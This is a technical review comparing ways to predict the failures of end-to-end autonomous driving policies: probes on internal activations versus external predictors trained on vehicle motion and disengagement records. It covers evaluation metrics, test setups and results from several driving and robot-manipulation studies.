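# Whether a driving policy can predict its own failures or needs a separate predictor

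## What it means for a driving policy to predict its own failures

A driving policy is the learned model in an automated vehicle that turns sensor input, the vehicle's current state and a route command into a planned path or into steering and speed. A failure predictor is any mechanism that scores how likely the policy is to fail, now or within a stated time, often about two seconds. A high score can prompt a human driver to take over, or it can trigger an automatic manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe state.

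Researchers disagree about where the failure score should come from. Some take it from the policy itself, using the numbers it computes while planning or some measure of its confidence. Others build a separate predictor from data that an observer outside the policy could record, such as camera images, the car's motion and the outcomes of earlier drives.

### From cameras to a planned path

Engineers traditionally built automated driving as a chain of separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as end-to-end when its developers optimise the whole mapping from driving inputs to driving outputs for the final driving task. An end-to-end policy may still contain recognisable parts. One much-studied example is VAD (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which plans from camera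 images.

Suppose a car running VAD is waiting at a junction to turn left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. A van is approaching from the other direction, and a pedestrian is near the crossing on the side road. One network turns images from the cameras around the car into features, and another rearranges these into a grid that represents the scene from above. VAD then fills a set of vectors, called queries, with information from the relevant parts of the grid. From the agent queries, it decodes where the van and the pedestrian are, which way they face and several paths each might take, with a probability for each path. From the map queries, it decodes lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings. Another vector, the ego query, represents the car itself and draws information from the agent queries and then from the map queries. A small network called the planning head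 combines the result with the command "turn left" and, optionally, the car's current state, and outputs a path for the car.

The network's internal activations are all the values it computes between the images and the planned path. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested failure predictors on VAD in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, using 512 activations from the last stage before the planning head. The path consists of twelve numbers, which give six positions over the next three seconds. VAD assigns probabilities to what other vehicles might do but not to the failure of its own plan, so that probability has to be derived from something else.

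### What a predictor may read

| Source | At the junction | Access |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own confidence | Probabilities for the van's possible paths, or the spread of the plan over repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off | Depends on whether the policy emits it |
| Internal activations | The 512 numbers that feed the planning head | White-box |
| Emitted path | The six planned positions | Black-box |
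| Vehicle's motion | How the car is moving as it reaches the line | Black-box |
| Raw input | The camera images | Black-box |
| Past outcomes | Earlier collisions or takeovers here or in similar scenes | Black-box |

A white-box predictor uses the policy's activations, gradients or attention. A black-box predictor uses no internals, but the information it receives can vary widely. It may get only the front camera image, or it may get the full planned path, which is a product of everything the policy computed. Advani and colleagues' strongest black-box predictor for VAD uses 24 numbers: twelve for the path, nine for the vehicle's motion and three for the route command. A predictor of this kind, an output-and-state baseline, is the natural comparison for one that uses activations.

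Confidence does not fit neatly into either category. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) classes it as white-box when it comes from monitoring the network's internal behaviour, but a policy can also output a confidence value alongside its other outputs. This does not guarantee that the rest of the system acts on the value. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes a case in openpilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance software, in which sunlight blinded the camera. The perception system correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the vehicle ahead, but the planner handled that uncertainty badly and the car accelerated into the vehicle. A predictor that monitored the uncertainty might have raised an alarm.

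Past outcomes mostly enter at an earlier stage, as the examples from which a predictor learns. That role matters for what "self" means.

### Three meanings of "self"

The claim that a policy predicts its own failures may mean that the information used for the prediction comes from the policy, that the policy's own network computes the score, or that the failures in the training examples are the policy's. In practice, a method can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

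In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) attach a probe to a policy whose weights stay fixed. A probe is a small model trained to read some quantity from another model's activations, in this case whether a failure is approaching. The probe is trained on failures from the policy's own drives, but it is a separate model that produces the score and never influences the driving.

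Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, come closer to a policy that issues its own warning. They present one architecture that outputs steering, speed and how hazardous the scene is for the driving model. But they trained the driving model on one third of their data and the failure predictor on another third, because a driving model makes too few errors on its own training scenes for those errors to be representative. The predictor is specific to that driving model mainly because its labels record where that model went wrong. The same is true of the black-box predictor that Advani and colleagues trained on VAD's errors.

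Despite its name, SelfOracle, a tool presented by Stocco and colleagues, is not "self" in any of these senses. It passes camera images through an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it. The autoencoder trains only on normal driving, so it reconstructs unfamiliar scenes less accurately. The size of the error serves as a novelty score, a measure of how unlike the training data an input is. SelfOracle uses neither the driving policy's activations nor its failures. It would give the same image the same score for any policy trained on the same images, although Stocco and colleagues call this a self-assessment of the driving system's confidence.

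The term "introspective" is no more precise. Advani and colleagues use it for work by Yatbaz and colleagues, who classify a detector's activations, and also for work by Kuhn and colleagues, who treat the driving system as a black box and predict disengagements from vehicle state and counts of detected objects.

### What counts as a failure

A common way to label failures is to compare the policy with a human driver. Hecker and colleagues define three versions of this label. In the strictest, the policy fails if its steering-wheel angle differs from the driver's by at least 5 degrees, or its speed by at least 2 km/h, at any sampled moment within the next two seconds. In the loosest, the limits are 10 degrees and 5 km/h. Advani and colleagues have several labels, one of which is a mean distance of more than 2 metres between the planned and human paths over the six positions.

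Such labels can count safe driving as a failure at junctions. Guan and colleagues point out that a vehicle at an unprotected turn may wait, creep forward or proceed, depending on subtle cues. If the human driver waited and the policy plans to creep at 1.2 metres per second, its six planned positions are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 3.0 and 3.6 metres ahead of the human's. The mean is 2.1 metres, so the frame counts as a failure even if creeping was safe. Hecker and colleagues had a related problem. Their driving model was not given the route, so part of its "failure" at intersections came from having no information about which way the driver meant to go.

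Stocco and colleagues reject steering error as a label because nobody generally knows the best steering angle for a new scene, and even if they did, the threshold for calling a deviation an error would be arbitrary. They count collisions and departures from the road instead. Liang and colleagues count collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route, and they label every frame in the two seconds before such an event as positive. This standard is clearer, but it marks how close a frame is in time to a bad event rather than when the policy first went wrong, a limit the paper acknowledges.

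On public roads, the usual record of failure is the disengagement, when automated driving ends because the system gives up control or a human takes it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) separates passive disengagements, in which the vehicle's subsystems detect a fault or a danger, from active ones, in which the driver steps in although the system has detected nothing. An active disengagement may therefore point to a silent failure, in which the system gives no warning and asks for no help, or to a nervous driver. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an earlier analysis in which test drivers began 80% of disengagements, out of discomfort with a manoeuvre or as a precaution, and another that counted an average of one accident per 178 disengagements. A predictor trained on raw disengagements will partly learn to predict when people lose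 trust. *DRARL* (2025) treats sorting disengagements as a separate task, and its method recognised 2,221 of 2,400 frames from what it terms casual disengagements and 568 of 600 from disengagements in which the policy had not failed.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded sensor data and produces plans that no vehicle carries out. If the human driver in the recording waited at the line, the next frame shows the car at the line, whatever the policy planned. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, usually in a simulator. If it creeps into the junction, the next images come from a metre further on, and the policy has to cope with the position it has put itself in, whether or not the van brakes.

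Guan and colleagues give several reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. Open-loop tests judge the policy only in situations that a human driver's choices produced. They often penalise valid alternatives and typically leave out the reactions of other road users. Closed-loop results depend on the simulator, on chance events in it and on the controller that converts a path into steering. On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, the larger version of VAD had an average path error of 0.72 metres and a planned collision rate of 0.22%. These open-loop figures don't show whether VAD could recover after misjudging the start of a turn.

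The difference between open-loop and closed-loop testing also matters when comparing failure predictors. Advani and colleagues tested their predictor on VAD in open loop. Liang and colleagues ran VAD and two other policies on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator, and scored their probe against the failures that followed. If two such studies reach different conclusions about the same policy, the reason may be how they tested it rather than the policy's activations.

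### How to score a predictor

Most of the studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure, so chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a predictor gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two frames that precede failures, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 to three safe frames. Of the six possible pairs of a failure frame and a safe frame, only the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

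AUROC does not determine the threshold for sounding an alarm. In the example, a threshold of 0.35 catches both failures with one false alarm, while a threshold of 0.7 catches one failure with none. A predictor can rank frames well but still warn poorly, especially when failures are rare. Liang and colleagues' probe reached an AUROC of 0.833 on the DriveTransformer policy, almost exactly the value in the example. When the threshold was set so that at most 5% of negative frames triggered an alarm, the probe flagged 30% of the frames in the two seconds before a failure. For this reason, they also report a PR-AUC of 0.261, a measure that accounts for how many alarms are genuine.

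The value also depends on how failure is defined. Advani and colleagues' output-and-state baseline reached 0.924 when failure meant a mean path error above 2 metres, and 0.703 when it meant a plan that would pass within 1 metre of another road user. The baseline's inputs include the planned path, which is used to compute path error, but not the future movements of other road users, which affect clearance.

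Pooling easy and hard situations can also make a predictor look better than it is. The route command alone predicted errors of more than 10 degrees in the plan's final heading with an AUROC of 0.795. Such errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so a predictor that uses only a command such as "turn left" ranks most pairs of failures and non-failures correctly. Among strongly curved paths, where these errors were most frequent, every predictor that Advani and colleagues tried performed close to chance.

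### The two positions

Liang and colleagues argue for predicting failures from the policy's internal activations. A policy that relates a van, the lane and its own intended turn has already computed much of the information needed for a warning, and a small probe can read it out without a second perception system. The opposing view is that a separate predictor can predict failures from inputs, vehicle behaviour and past outcomes. Stocco and colleagues stress that such a predictor requires no change to the policy and does not depend on its architecture. Advani and colleagues add that activations may predict failure well but still provide no information beyond what the planned path and the car's motion provide.

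Four disagreements lie behind this question. The first is whether a predictor must be trained on failures. Stocco and colleagues argue that truly unexpected conditions are unknown in advance, since developers would otherwise have trained on them, so a predictor can learn only what normal driving looks like. Hecker and colleagues and Liang and colleagues do train on failures. The second is whether access to the policy's activations improves a predictor that already has the policy's outputs and the vehicle's state. The third is whether a predictor's score shows self-knowledge. A left turn across traffic is hard for almost any policy, so a high score there may reflect the junction more than anything particular to the policy being tested. The fourth is whether the policy and its predictor miss the same cases. If low sun hides a van from the cameras, the van may be missing from the policy's activations,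 and any predictor that uses the same images may miss it too, but a record of earlier collisions at that junction would be unaffected.

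## The case for reading the policy's internal activations

The argument for a white-box predictor starts from the idea that the policy has already worked out which road users, lanes and manoeuvres matter. Liang and colleagues add that a warning should track the policy's developing decisions, because an unusual scene does not always lead to a failure. A policy may drive well through heavy snow that was absent from its training and then misjudge an ordinary left turn. The activations are part of the decision process, so they could help to tell these cases apart. They also contain information that is missing from the output. For example, the twelve numbers of VAD's path give the car's intended positions but not how the policy represented the van when it chose them. Because the policy computes its activations before the car moves, they may also show signs of trouble before the driving does. Liang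 and colleagues present activations as a complement to monitors of paths and controls.

### From tokens to a warning score

The Structured Representation Probe tests the argument. At every step of a drive, it takes three sets of vectors, called tokens, from the frozen policy. Actor tokens represent the surrounding road users, ego tokens represent the car's motion and intended manoeuvre, and map tokens represent lanes, junctions and stop lines.

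The probe computes a single number, called a logit, for each token. It rescales the token's entries using statistics from the training routes, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, and adds up the products and a constant. The logit is high when the token resembles those that preceded failures. The list of weights is called a risk direction. The probe has one risk direction for all actor tokens, one for ego tokens and one for map tokens, because the policy's activations may represent a dangerous van differently from a dangerous road layout.

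A weighted sum is deliberately too simple to calculate from two positions and two speeds whether the van and the car will meet. If it still predicts failures, the policy's activations must already represent something closely related to the danger, in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A scene may contain many tokens and only one that matters, so the probe has to combine the logits without losing the important one. It uses log-mean-exp pooling:

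g = τ · log[(exp(ℓ₁/τ) + exp(ℓ₂/τ) + … + exp(ℓ_N/τ)) / N]

Here N is the number of tokens, ℓ₁ to ℓ_N are their logits, and τ is a temperature that controls how much the highest logits dominate. Liang and colleagues set τ to 1. The warning score is r = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), which lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the van's token has a logit of 2, the ego token 1 and the token for the nearest lane −3. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.05, which average 3.39. The logarithm of 3.39 is 1.22, so the warning score is 0.77. A plain average of the three logits would be 0, for a score of 0.50, because the harmless lane would cancel out the van and the ego token. Taking only the highest logit would give a score of 0.88 but ignore the ego token.

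Dividing by N keeps the score from rising just because the policy has more tokens. If each of the three tokens were listed twice, g would stay at 1.22, whereas without the division it would rise from 2.32 to 3.01. Harmless tokens can still lower the score. If twenty parked cars with logits of −3 joined the scene, g would fall to −0.72 and the warning score to 0.33, even though the van would be just as dangerous. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that each source counts in proportion to its share of the tokens unless some logits are large enough to dominate.

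The probe learns to give higher scores to the steps labelled positive. CARLA runs at 20 steps a second, so a collision at step 500 makes steps 460 to 500, the two seconds before it, positive. Positive steps are rare, so errors on them count more heavily in training. Three auxiliary outputs learn to predict the kind of failure: a collision with a vehicle or pedestrian, a collision with a static object, or a rule violation, which includes leaving the route. These outputs help shape the risk directions during training, but only the general score r triggers the alarm.

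### How well the probe warned

Liang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of their three policies, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD. They used 132 of the Bench2Drive routes for training, 44 for choosing settings and 44 for testing, with no overlap. They compared the probe with three scores computed from the policies' outputs. Temporal consistency measures how much recent plans and controls change from one step to the next. Task-Aware Risk samples alternative arrangements of the nearby traffic and checks how they affect the current plan. Task-Relevant Failure Detection compares the cost of the plan in the expected scene with its cost in alternative scenes.

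Temporal consistency had the highest AUROC of the three on every policy:

| Policy | Predictor | AUROC | PR-AUC | Failures with a warning | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Probe | 0.833 | 0.261 | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 0.127 | 50.5% | 0.63 s |
| UniAD | Probe | 0.868 | 0.339 | 72.5% | 1.12 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 0.167 | 57.3% | 0.77 s |
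| VAD | Probe | 0.853 | 0.320 | 71.3% | 1.23 s |
| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 0.131 | 72.3% | 1.16 s |

In the last two columns, alarms are again limited to at most 5% of negative frames. A failure counts as having a warning if at least one alarm came in the two seconds before it, and the mean lead time counts every missed failure as zero. For the failures the probe caught, the first alarm came about 1.4 seconds ahead on DriveTransformer and 1.7 seconds ahead on VAD.

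The probe ranks frames better on all three policies, but it clearly improves the share of failures with a warning only on UniAD. On VAD, Task-Aware Risk warned of the most failures, 73.9%, with an AUROC of just 0.677. This is partly because a predictor has 40 chances to raise an alarm before each failure and needs only one. On DriveTransformer, Task-Relevant Failure Detection had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance, and still gave a warning before 32% of failures. If a single alarm is enough to make a driver take over, the probe's advantage on DriveTransformer is much smaller than its AUROC suggests. The alarm rate is also far too high for a real car, because at 20 frames a second, false alarms on 5% of frames average one frame per second of safe driving.

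The probe was worse at distinguishing upcoming failures from normal driving further in advance. When Liang and colleagues moved the evaluation window from one second to three, its AUROC on DriveTransformer fell from 0.856 to 0.803. On average, the probe warned earlier on routes with static collisions or rule violations than on routes with collisions involving vehicles or pedestrians. This makes sense because a guardrail or stop line is in place well before the car reaches it, whereas another driver may do something unexpected at the last moment.

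The scores for actor, ego and map tokens gave some support to the idea that each kind carries different evidence. Actor and ego scores rose before collisions, while the map score changed little. Before rule violations, the map score rose sharply and approached the ego score.

### Where the warning comes from

To find out which activations mattered, Liang and colleagues retrained the DriveTransformer probe on different subsets of tokens. A probe trained on ego tokens alone gave a warning before 49.5% of failures, with a mean lead time of 0.704 seconds, almost the same as the full probe. Without ego tokens, the probe gave a warning before 31.0% of failures.

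They then tested the full probe on a new set of 220 routes, deleting one kind of token at a time without retraining. Deleting the ego tokens lowered AUROC from 0.807 to 0.716 and the share of failures with a warning from 68.1% to 41.1%. Deleting the actor tokens lowered AUROC only to 0.785, and deleting the map tokens barely changed it.

The AUROC results from the retraining experiment are less consistent. A probe trained on actor tokens alone reached 0.812, compared with 0.795 for one trained on ego tokens alone. But a probe trained on actor and map tokens together reached only 0.784, even though it had access to everything the actor-only probe had. Differences of two or three hundredths between retrained probes are therefore weak evidence about which tokens contain more information. The larger drops in warnings, which appeared in both experiments, are better evidence that the ego tokens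 matter most.

This result fits the claim that the policy's decision contains information about upcoming failures, but the probe may only be picking up the planned path and the car's motion, which the ego tokens lie closest to. Liang and colleagues did not compare the probe with a predictor trained on those outputs.

The training signal made more difference than the pooling rule. Removing the three auxiliary outputs lowered PR-AUC from 0.261 to 0.224 and AUROC from 0.833 to 0.793. Replacing log-mean-exp pooling with a plain average lowered PR-AUC only to 0.251. Dilution from pooling therefore seems to be a modest problem in these tests, perhaps because the learned weights compensate for it.

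### New routes and running costs

A probe could do well by memorising which activations occur at dangerous places on its training routes. The 44 test routes partly control for this, and Liang and colleagues also tested on two more sets of routes. On the 220 new Bench2Drive routes, AUROC was 0.807 for DriveTransformer, 0.864 for UniAD and 0.923 for VAD. On 20 routes from the CARLA Leaderboard 2.0, another collection of driving tasks, it was 0.769, 0.829 and 0.878 respectively.

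They also kept the alarm thresholds chosen on the original validation routes, as a developer would have to do in practice. With these thresholds, the probes raised false alarms on 2.7% to 6.4% of negative frames. They gave warnings for 69% to 72% of failures on the new Bench2Drive routes and 50% to 68% on the Leaderboard routes. The probes thus kept most of their value on unfamiliar roads, though all those roads were in the same simulator.

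The probe needs far less computation than a second perception system would. It has between 800 and 2,300 parameters. On an Nvidia A100 processor, computing the warning score took 1.89 milliseconds for UniAD, 3.37 for VAD and 6.47 for DriveTransformer, or 0.20%, 1.58% and 2.67% of each policy's own running time.

Most of the effort comes earlier, when developers have to let the policy fail often enough to train the probe. They must also repeat the training for each new policy. In their survey of models that judge robot behaviour, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) also note that monitors inside a policy can signal a failure before it shows in the scene, but that each policy needs its own, while an external monitor can serve many policies.

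### Predicting whether a plan will cause a collision

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, address the narrower problem of predicting whether the path the policy has just planned will bring the car too close to another road user. Many end-to-end planners train partly on a collision loss, which penalizes such paths. Computing this loss requires knowing where other road users go next, so developers can compute it on recorded drives but not while the car is driving. Xiong and colleagues therefore trained a monitor called RiskMonitor to predict whether the loss would be above zero.

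RiskMonitor works with frozen planners and comes in two versions. The first reads only a planning token for the car and a motion token for each road user. It uses attention, which lets the planning token draw more on some road users than on others, so it is more flexible than a linear probe. The second also receives geometry, mainly the distance between each road user's predicted path and the car's planned path at each future moment.

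Xiong and colleagues trained both versions on 700 nuScenes scenes and tested them on 150 others in open loop. They counted a plan as a collision if it came within 1 metre of where another road user actually went, which happened in 7.4% to 8.1% of frames, depending on the planner. One baseline was a fixed rule that checks whether the planned path overlaps with the path the planner forecast for any other road user. The table gives AUROC followed by average precision, a measure similar to PR-AUC.

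| Planner | Overlap rule | Tokens only | Tokens and geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.786 / 0.366 | 0.824 / 0.360 | 0.903 / 0.618 |
| VAD | 0.716 / 0.379 | 0.851 / 0.402 | 0.907 / 0.510 |
| GenAD | 0.769 / 0.442 | 0.873 / 0.461 | 0.903 / 0.560 |
| SparseDrive | 0.778 / 0.475 | 0.876 / 0.460 | 0.908 / 0.546 |

The tokens contain information about collisions. The token-only version had a significantly higher AUROC than the rule on every planner except UniAD, but its average precision did not differ significantly from the rule's on any of the four planners. The rule was usually right when the planner's forecast showed an overlap, but it flagged only 45% to 61% of collisions. It gave every frame without a forecast overlap a score of zero, whereas the monitor could still rank those frames.

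Adding geometry improved both measures on all four planners. This is a little surprising, because the planner computes its predicted paths from the same tokens, so the geometry should contain little that the tokens lack. Most likely, a small monitor trained on a limited number of collisions did not learn to reconstruct the distances from the tokens. The white-box argument may still be right that the activations contain the information a warning needs, even if a small readout cannot extract all of it.

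RiskMonitor sometimes warned of collisions with road users that the planner had failed to detect. Such cases made up 10.6% to 20.7% of collisions. The token-only version distinguished them from normal driving about as well as it did other collisions, with AUROCs between 0.818 and 0.893. But at a threshold with 10% false positives, it caught a smaller share of these collisions than of others on every planner, so gaps in the planner's perception weaken the monitor.

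Xiong and colleagues also counted each run of consecutive alarms as one event, which is closer to what a driver would experience. The version with geometry caught 34% to 54% of collision episodes with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds. They do not claim the monitor is ready for road use, and they note that 50 minutes of test driving is too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour.

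### Braking on the alarm

Xiong and colleagues ran a closed-loop test in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates camera images of dangerous situations from real recordings. They ran UniAD 1,000 times and had the car brake to a standstill as soon as RiskMonitor's score crossed its threshold. Without a monitor, UniAD collided in 63.9% of runs. Braking reduced this to 26.5% when RiskMonitor used tokens alone and 23.7% when it used tokens and geometry.

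The overlap rule lowered the collision rate to 33.3%, so braking on any reasonable signal accounted for much of the improvement. The activations helped most when another vehicle approached head-on. In those scenarios, UniAD collided in 85.2% of runs on its own, 81.6% with the rule and 43.6% with the token-only monitor. Adding geometry to the monitor raised that last figure to 55.6%, but gave better results than tokens alone when the other vehicle was stationary or came from the side.

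The test could not measure the harm of unnecessary braking, because every scenario was dangerous. A monitor that raised an alarm in every run might also have done well. The experiment still shows that warnings from a policy's activations can come early enough to prevent some collisions the policy would otherwise cause.

### The precedent from robot manipulation

Researchers in robot manipulation have tested similar probes on a wider range of tasks. Their policies are often vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "put the pot on the stove" and output the robot's movements. A manipulation failure is usually an unfinished task, so these results apply to driving only by analogy. But they help show whether a probe can recognise failure in a task it wasn't trained on, which the driving studies leave open.

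In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) began by plotting a robot-control model's internal activations in two dimensions. Activations from failed attempts at different tasks clustered in the same region, which they call a failure zone. In one example, the activations stayed outside this zone while the robot worked normally and entered it after the robot dropped a pot.

Gu and colleagues' detector reads activations from the model's last layer before it produces an action. One version uses a small network that scores each moment separately and keeps a running total. The other uses an LSTM, a network that carries memory from one moment to the next. Both learn from attempts labelled only as successes or failures, with no record of when things went wrong. Gu and colleagues use conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold that varies over time, based on how high the score rises during successful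 attempts. New successful attempts should cross it no more often than a chosen rate. This guarantee depends on the new attempts being like those used to set the threshold.

The detector was trained on some tasks and tested on others. Averaged over four combinations of model and simulated benchmark, AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.780 for the simpler network and 0.770 for the LSTM. The best alternative, which also used activations, reached 0.739 by measuring how close each one was to stored activations from failed and successful attempts. Methods based on the probabilities of the model's output tokens did no better than 0.616.

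On two of the four combinations, a detector that compared several sampled actions or successive plans outperformed SAFE on unseen tasks. Gu and colleagues argue that sampling ten actions makes large models too slow for a real robot, whereas SAFE adds less than a millisecond. On a real robot arm, with 13 tasks and 60 attempts at each, the simpler version of SAFE performed best on unseen tasks.

Those AUROC figures use the highest score from the entire attempt, including scores from after the mistake, so they measure how well SAFE recognises failed attempts, which is easier than predicting failure. Gu and colleagues separately compared alarm times with human judgements of when each failure occurred and found that some alarms could come before the failure.

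### Later probes for robot policies

A probe trained on activations recorded after a mug has fallen may learn what a fallen mug looks like. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* by training their probe, VLA-TuG, only on the part of a failed attempt that precedes the mistake.

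Each detector's score is the share of failures it caught before the mistake, averaged over false-positive rates up to 40%. A perfect detector would score 100 and a random one at most about 20. On kinds of manipulation absent from training, VLA-TuG scored 39.0 and the LSTM version of SAFE 30.1. On new combinations of familiar skills and objects, VLA-TuG scored 47.0, the simpler version of SAFE 46.2 and the LSTM version 41.2. On individual new tasks, both versions of SAFE scored slightly higher than VLA-TuG. ActProbe, a detector based on the robot's actions, scored below both versions of SAFE on unseen tasks in these tests. On a real robot, VLA-TuG had the highest score, but it was only 25.8, so no detector gave reliable early warning on unseen tasks.

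SAFE guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues also set a limit on missed failures, and their procedure returns no threshold if the data cannot support both limits. It returned none in between 4 and 7 of 14 runs, depending on the limits. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every run that produced a threshold. On unseen tasks, the limit on false alarms held in only 40% to 86% of those runs.

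Another recent approach tries to make the warning understandable. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned collection. They name a feature only if it reliably coincides with a recognisable fact, such as the gripper being about to close. They can then explain an alarm by the features that contributed to it. For example, if the feature for closing the gripper is active but the one for being near the bowl is not, the explanation is that the policy is about to close the gripper too early.

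The named features detected failures about as well as the full activations. On one model in simulation, the features had an AUROC of 0.991 and raised false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 0.988 and 6% for the full activations. On a physical robot, the main detector scored only 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another, with uncertainty ranges that included chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weaker results to operators stopping the robot about two seconds after it went wrong, which left few examples of failure to learn from.

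### Whether the policy uses what a probe finds

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about failure that a small model can read, but not that the policy uses this information when it plans. For example, a policy might represent a pedestrian's clothing only because its vision network represents everything in the image.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined both issues for a policy's information about surrounding vehicles. They studied a policy trained to copy human drivers, another trained by trial and error in simulation, and SMART, a model that predicts the movements of several vehicles at once. The first two receive the positions of vehicles and map elements rather than camera images. Jeon and colleagues divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained linear probes to predict which square another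 vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Probes on the activations outperformed probes on the raw input, so the policies had computed useful information about where other vehicles were going.

They then examined the moments before collisions in the first two policies. The probe's signal was weak and spread out until the last ten steps, or one second, before impact, when it became concentrated on the area close to the car. This is a problem for the claim that a policy already represents which road users matter. Policies trained on more data became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but still did not clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away.

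The finding suggests that a warning about another vehicle may come late when it depends on the policy having detected the danger. It does not rule out earlier warnings, because Jeon and colleagues looked only at collisions that the policies failed to avoid. A policy that had represented the other vehicle clearly two seconds earlier might have avoided the collision. A failure probe can also use other evidence, such as an unstable plan or the absence of a strong response to a nearby vehicle.

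Jeon and colleagues tested whether the policies use their predictions by changing the activations directly. They scaled the probe's weights for a particular future position and added them to the activations for another vehicle, which in effect moved that vehicle's predicted position. In some cases they moved it into the car's path, and in others they corrected a mistaken prediction. A second probe, attached to a later layer, showed whether the car's own plan changed in response. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the copying policy, 37 of 58 for the policy trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for SMART.

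These results suggest that the policies often use what they represent about other vehicles. But in about four in ten cases the plan did not change, either because the policy did not use the prediction or because the intervention was too weak. The test measured the plan through a probe rather than by letting the car drive. Only 34 of the 181 cases involved correcting a mistake.

Ahmed and colleagues ran a more direct test on simulated robots by holding a named feature at a high value and watching how the arm moved. In one model, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion features, raising the share of such movements from at most 25% to at least 92%. In another model, the feature predicted the movement correctly under normal conditions, but increasing it moved the arm along the right axis in the opposite direction. A probe's weights can therefore identify something the policy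 uses and still give the wrong idea of how the policy uses it.

A warning system can use information in the policy's activations even if the policy ignores it. Such information could be especially valuable, since a braking system could act on it instead. Whether the policy uses the information does matter when engineers want to know why an alarm sounded or to repair the policy by changing its activations. Liang and colleagues describe their actor, ego and map scores as associations with failure and say that establishing causes would require interventions, which they have not run on their risk directions.

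## The case for a predictor outside the policy

A predictor outside the policy never reads the policy's activations, so nobody has to work out what they mean. It learns from records of what the car did and when it got into trouble. Eckehard Steinbach, whose group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) developed several such predictors with BMW, said "we completely ignore what the car thinks" when describing the approach in TUM's *New early warning system for self-driving cars* (2021).

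### Learning from takeovers

Kuhn's doctoral thesis, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), starts from the fact that a driving system can be confident and wrong. Suppose a car at a junction misjudges a van's speed and begins to turn in front of it. Everything inside the policy may look normal, but the safety driver brakes and the recording ends in a disengagement. A model trained on such recordings learns that the situation ended badly, however confident the system was.

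A car can also fail because of how its components interact, but Kuhn points out that most measures of uncertainty apply to a single model. A record of the car's behaviour captures a failure like the openpilot crash no matter which component caused it.

An outside predictor also doesn't need access to the policy's internals, so a fleet operator could in principle build one for a car whose manufacturer keeps the network secret. Any company that already runs test drives with safety drivers can get training data at little extra cost, since it can label the seconds before each takeover as a failure. If the company stores its recordings centrally, every car can benefit from the whole fleet's mistakes.

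The argument for learning from recorded failures supports a probe just as well. Liang and colleagues train their probe on such failures, so it can in principle learn to recognise situations in which the policy was confident and wrong. Any predictor can use outcomes as its labels, whether it reads activations, camera images or the car's speed. The arguments that favour an outside predictor in particular are that it needs no access to the policy's internals and that it covers the whole system. However, it is not fully independent of the model, since each trained predictor has learned where one particular system fails.

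### Vehicle motion and object counts

*Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) used data from three months of drives by BMW research vehicles. The predictor was an LSTM, as in one version of SAFE, and took as input the car's state and the number of objects the car had detected. It predicted disengagements up to seven seconds ahead with more than 80% accuracy. The object count came from the car's own perception system, so even this early predictor used some of what the car computed.

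In his thesis, Kuhn describes in more detail a version that doesn't use object counts. Its inputs are speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and turning rate. The data came from six months of driving on city streets and highways near Munich, which produced 2,549 disengagements. Kuhn took the ten seconds before each disengagement and an equal number of random ten-second stretches from drives without one. The classifier uses three seconds of data at a time, so its first prediction comes seven seconds before the disengagement.

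This version had an accuracy of 78.2% and an AUROC of 0.846 on a held-out test set of 255 failures and 255 successes. Its threshold was set slightly low to catch more failures, and it flagged 80% of them. The false alarm rate on the successes, calculated from these figures, was about 24%. It still flagged more than 75% of failures seven seconds ahead.

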